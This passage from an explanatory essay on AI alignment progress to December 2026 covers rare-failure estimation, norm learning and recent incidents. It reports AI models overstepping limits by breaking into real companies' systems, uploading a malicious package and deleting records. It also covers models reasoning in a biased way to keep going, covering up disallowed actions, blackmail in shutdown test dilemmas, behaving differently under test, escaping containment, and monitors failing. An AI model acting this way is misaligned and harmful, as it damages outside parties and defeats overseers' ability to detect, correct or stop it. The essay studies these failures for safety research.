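The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't require anyone to find a failure. Researchers record a network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and estimate how often those numbers would reach values that produce the bad output. In one version, they split each recording into a part that pushes towards that output and a remainder, then combine each such part with every remainder. Ten thousand recordings give 100 million combinations, some of which may reach those values even if none of the original recordings did.

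This assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the calculation only ensures that they are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still reach their extremes together. Suppose the output requires an extreme value of both parts, and each is extreme in 1% of inputs. The output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the parts are independent, but 1 in 100 if their extremes always coincide. In the second case, an estimate that assumes independence is a hundred times too low.

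Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches and that both beat plain sampling. They also propose training a model to reduce the estimated probability of bad behaviour, so that it could learn from failures nobody has yet seen. But they think strong guarantees will require better estimates. Their experiments estimate the chance that a small model produces one particular word, or part of a word, given inputs from a precisely specified distribution. Carrying out a harmful plan is much harder to define than producing a word, and nobody can specify the distribution of everything users will ask.

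*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is closer to practical use. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the first answer is fine. The paper's method estimates this chance for each test query and uses the highest estimates to predict the highest chance among a much larger number of queries. Engineers do something similar when they estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. Developers could draw test queries from past use or a small trial release and update the forecast once the model is in service, but a new kind of user or attack could still make it wrong.

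All of these calculations, including the simple count, also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognised tests and behaved well only during them could pass 3 billion without a failure, and the resulting bound would be correct for tests but would not apply to real use. This is a reason to combine testing with the kind of inspection Hendrycks and Steinhardt study, though neither method can yet show that a model isn't treating tests differently.

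### Who decides what counts as a failure?

People have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, studies how groups settle such questions. The aim of her 2023 senior fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences, is "normatively competent" AI that can understand, respect and take part in the process by which people make and change rules.

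Hadfield objects to treating human values as a fixed truth that developers can put into a machine. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, she called values an "equilibrium", meaning a pattern that a group settles into and can move away from. This challenges both ordinary training and assistance games, in which the person already knows what they want. If Hadfield is right, the machine needs to learn some things that no single person knows, and those things may change while it is learning.

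She described an experiment in which researchers showed people pictures of clothing. They asked one group whether an outfit had short sleeves and another whether the same outfit broke a rule against short sleeves. Logically the answers should match, but people were generally less likely to say that an outfit broke the rule than that it had short sleeves. An AI that learned from the first group's answers and then enforced the rule would therefore find more violations than people would. Developers who want a model to judge conduct should collect people's judgments about conduct rather than rely on factual descriptions.

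Hadfield's fellowship also includes fieldwork with an anthropologist and a primatologist among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. The researchers asked people whether they would help enforce a decision, such as an order that a man who stole a goat must pay three. People felt much less obliged to help if the elders hadn't announced their meeting in all the villages, which the rules require. Hadfield was still analysing the data when she was interviewed. If the pattern holds, an AI would need to know how the elders reached a decision, as well as what they decided, to predict whether the community would support it.

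This is also Hadfield's complaint about constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. A country's constitution comes with courts and procedures that interpret it and can revise those interpretations, but a model gets only the text. She suggests that an AI could watch how people react, as passengers on a bus do, or consult a specialised model or a "little jury" when it is unsure.

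Hadfield's evidence so far is about people, and she didn't report training an AI to learn norms this way. A system that learned a community's norms perfectly would also learn its prejudices, and it would need some reason not to enforce them. Hadfield answers that good institutions leave their rules open to challenge. That helps people who can take part in the process more than those the community excludes, and it doesn't settle which community's norms a company's model should follow when it has users in a hundred countries.

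### Newer projects

Adam Gleave's 2025 early-career project aims to test whether inspection methods work. One team will build models with sophisticated hidden behaviours, and another will develop tools to find and remove them. Because the first team knows what it hid, it can check how much the second missed. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), the work covers both backdoors, which attackers insert deliberately, and misalignment that arises by accident. Accidental misalignment is harder to imitate, since planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that developed over a long period of training.

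A concealed objective is what Leech and colleagues mean by Hard Problem 3. Schmidt Sciences labelled the project "Assurance", which makes some sense because auditing tools are useful whatever the cause of a fault, but anyone who looks only at the "Alignment" fellows will miss the project.

Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington, also an early-career fellow from 2025, is studying how using AI affects people. According to Schmidt Sciences, she plans to train language models that adapt to one another, to simulate how people might adapt to AI. She wants to use this to train systems that suit each user without manipulating them, and that change the user's behaviour as little as possible. The last aim needs care, because a good tutor changes a student's behaviour on purpose. The simulated people may also adapt differently from real ones, just as the language model's judgments of GOOD's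 robot tasks showed a larger advantage than human ratings did.

The 2026 fellows received their awards in October and have only plans so far. Two of them plan to work on groups of AI agents, one of Manyika's examples for item 3. Sahar Abdelnabi, at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, wants to stop agents from trusting one another too readily, using several layers of defence so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. According to Kohlhaas, Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon University will look for ways for agents to verify one another's commitments and for people to follow the checks. Maksym Andriushchenko, also in Tübingen, will work on measuring AI's capabilities and risks.

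Francis Bach, a senior fellow at the French research institute Inria, plans an auditing system separate from the AI it checks. ELLIS says the system will compare the AI's behaviour with explicit safety constraints and assess whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the AI needs more information or should defer. In the off-switch game, the machine defers because it is uncertain, so a wrongly confident machine won't defer. An external auditor could catch that mistake, provided people had written the right constraints and the AI couldn't get around the auditor.

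## How close to solved is the problem in December 2026?

Manyika counts a problem as solved if researchers stay significantly ahead of it. By that measure, nobody had solved Hard Problem 3 by December 2026. Developers had become good at training out misbehaviour they could describe and test for. But during 2026 several companies' models broke into real organisations' computers, in Anthropic's case under conditions the company had never thought to test.

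### Break-ins during safety tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking skill by having a model break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the exercises, which an outside company had built, gave them access. The instructions didn't list which systems the models could attack.

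- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was seeing a replica of the whole internet, and broke into unrelated accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake.
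- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort the task.

In July, Anthropic thought the cases it had found were closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

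Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It calls the other fault recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between copies of the model and no goal beyond the exercise, so the incidents look more like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball than like deceptive alignment.

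That conclusion covers only these four cases. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the things Claude and other AI systems have done. A configuration mistake can't explain every break-in either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

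OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

In the off-switch game, an uncertain machine should announce its plan and wait for a person to respond. No person took part in the Claude models' runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so nobody could have responded. A person on call might have prevented some of the damage, but only if the models had been uncertain enough to ask.

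Newer Claude models do better in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the exercise was simulated, which was true this time. The test can't show whether they can recognise a simulation or would call any situation one, because either kind of model would get the same score.

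### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Anthropic's results on shaping a model's goals are more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas after different kinds of extra training. In one, the model learns from emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of this is having an affair, so it could try blackmail. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

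| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 29 million | 3% |
| More of those examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, even though in the advice a person faces the choice and the AI only advises. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution that Anthropic has written for it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't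 specifically about blackmail.

The researchers also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so the direct training had mostly made the test less useful as a warning.

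Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' success is compatible with this, because it shows only that such training can work. They also saw training fail to generalise, and could tell the failures from the successes only by using tests on which they hadn't trained.

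Success on one distant test also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, which should include Opus 4.7, the model that attacked a real company. They don't claim that the techniques would prevent reward hacking if a model's other training encouraged it, and they say that aligning superintelligent AI is still an unsolved problem.

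### Noticing a problem and stopping it

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report by two outside testers, found several gaps in how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. OpenAI says it has since patched the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but METR, the evaluation group where Rein works, has not evaluated the repairs, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In March, METR (2026) had found weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring, though none that severely undermined the company's main safety claims.

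Outside scrutiny is becoming more regular. In November, OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (Steinhardt's laboratory), as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Stopping a model is also an engineering problem. In September, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The theorems about off switches assume that the switch works. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, so the system fails safely.

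Thirty-five seconds is short compared with a run of 10 hours or more, so the longer delay is probably in noticing that something is wrong. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover this until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents it had studied. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated, as Mythos 5 had.

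Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make it more urgent to read a network's internal activity directly, as Hendrycks's fellowship project aims to do.

### AI that works on AI

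AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Models help build their successors, so self-improving systems, another of Manyika's examples, exist in a loose sense.

Some of this work improves safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it in runs of about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

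The agents could improve so quickly because they had scores to optimize. Researchers can use MASK to score deception, though it misses systems that lie consistently. Chen and colleagues left out problems without an objective score, such as supervising systems on tasks that people can't judge well. Capabilities research often has objective scores, so automation could speed it up more than the hardest alignment work.

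Laboratories have responded by restricting how they train models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a sequence in which the company isolates models during research, monitors them closely while staff use them, and adds further protections before release. OpenAI has also ended internet access while training its most advanced models, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

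Anthropic has slowed down slightly. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation that could impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

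Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and all of its competitors' work continue during the delay. The delay could still be worth more than 3 days to safety, because Anthropic's alignment researchers can work for all six weeks.

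A voluntary delay by one company can't do much more than this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman go further and call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Rival companies and countries would have to agree on these limits, and there would have to be some way to check that they comply.

### Groups of agents and dangerous abilities

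Each Claude incident involved a single copy of a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. This was true at all four companies in the study, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), but the agents were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

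Models' lack of skill limits the harm they can do, but this protection weakens as they improve. By September, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" on its cybersecurity risk scale, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is close to what Manyika seems to mean by gain-of-function risk. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model, so safety now depends much more on whether those safeguards work.

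### What would a proof have to cover?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, the two industries Russell uses as models, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration and offers initial guidelines.

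AI has made mathematical proofs much easier to write, and computers can check every step. This removes a practical obstacle to provably beneficial AI, but people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose Anthropic had proved that nothing a model did on a disconnected network could affect an outside company. The proof would have been correct, but the break-ins would still have happened because the network was connected.

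A proof about the model's behaviour could fail in a different way. Opus 4.7 mistook the real company it attacked for part of the exercise, so a proof that it never attacked targets it had identified as off limits would not have protected the company. It would be better to prove that the model never enters a system without permission, but this would require a definition of permission precise enough to handle a real company that shares a name with a fictional one.

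Proofs are more promising for the containment around a model. Engineers can state precisely that no message may leave a test network, then prove that the software enforces this rule. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But someone would still have to install the software the way the proof assumes.

### Is alignment keeping up?

There is a reasonable case that current methods are working. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's production models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. Kutasov and colleagues, including Jan Leike, expect that scaling their techniques further will keep helping. Evan Hubinger, another co-author, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but he remained very worried about future ones.

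The case that capabilities are outrunning alignment rests largely on the companies' own reports. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. The company also expects monitoring models and reducing reward hacking to get harder as models advance, which is partly why it supports a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic, which has some of the best published alignment results, thus doubts that safety research will keep up without more time.

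Russell objects that the whole approach starts from the wrong design. The incidents fit that objection, since the models pursued an assigned task with too little doubt about whether people wanted them to. But uncertainty about goals might not have been enough to prevent the incidents. A machine that was unsure what people wanted but convinced that the network was simulated would have had little reason to ask. This is a version of Carey's objection to the off-switch theorem.

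The 2026 evidence best supports the second position. Current methods work on failures that researchers have identified, but serious new failures have appeared before anyone had a test for them.

Human-machine cooperation and norms are harder to judge. The best evidence on cooperation is still AssistanceZero's success in Minecraft. On norms, Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. In the original runs it had almost never questioned its authority, which Hadfield's normatively competent AI would have to do without such clues.

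| Manyika's example | Best evidence by December 2026 | Are researchers significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Models entered real systems; newer ones still misbehave about 30% of the time in a replica | No |
| Multi-agent systems | Agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but not do meaningful damage | Only in early 2026, and because the agents lacked skill |
| Goal misspecification and alignment | Training nearly eliminates some known failures but often carries over poorly | Only on known failures |
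| Self-improving systems | AI does more AI research; a six-week delay gains 2 to 3 days | No |
| Gain-of-function and catastrophic risks | Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Unclear; depends on untested safeguards holding |
| Provably beneficial systems | OpenAI still treats rigorous safety cases as an aspiration | No |
| Human-machine cooperation | Assistance games now work in Minecraft | Too early to say |
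| Normativity and plasticity | Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation but rarely looked for them | No |
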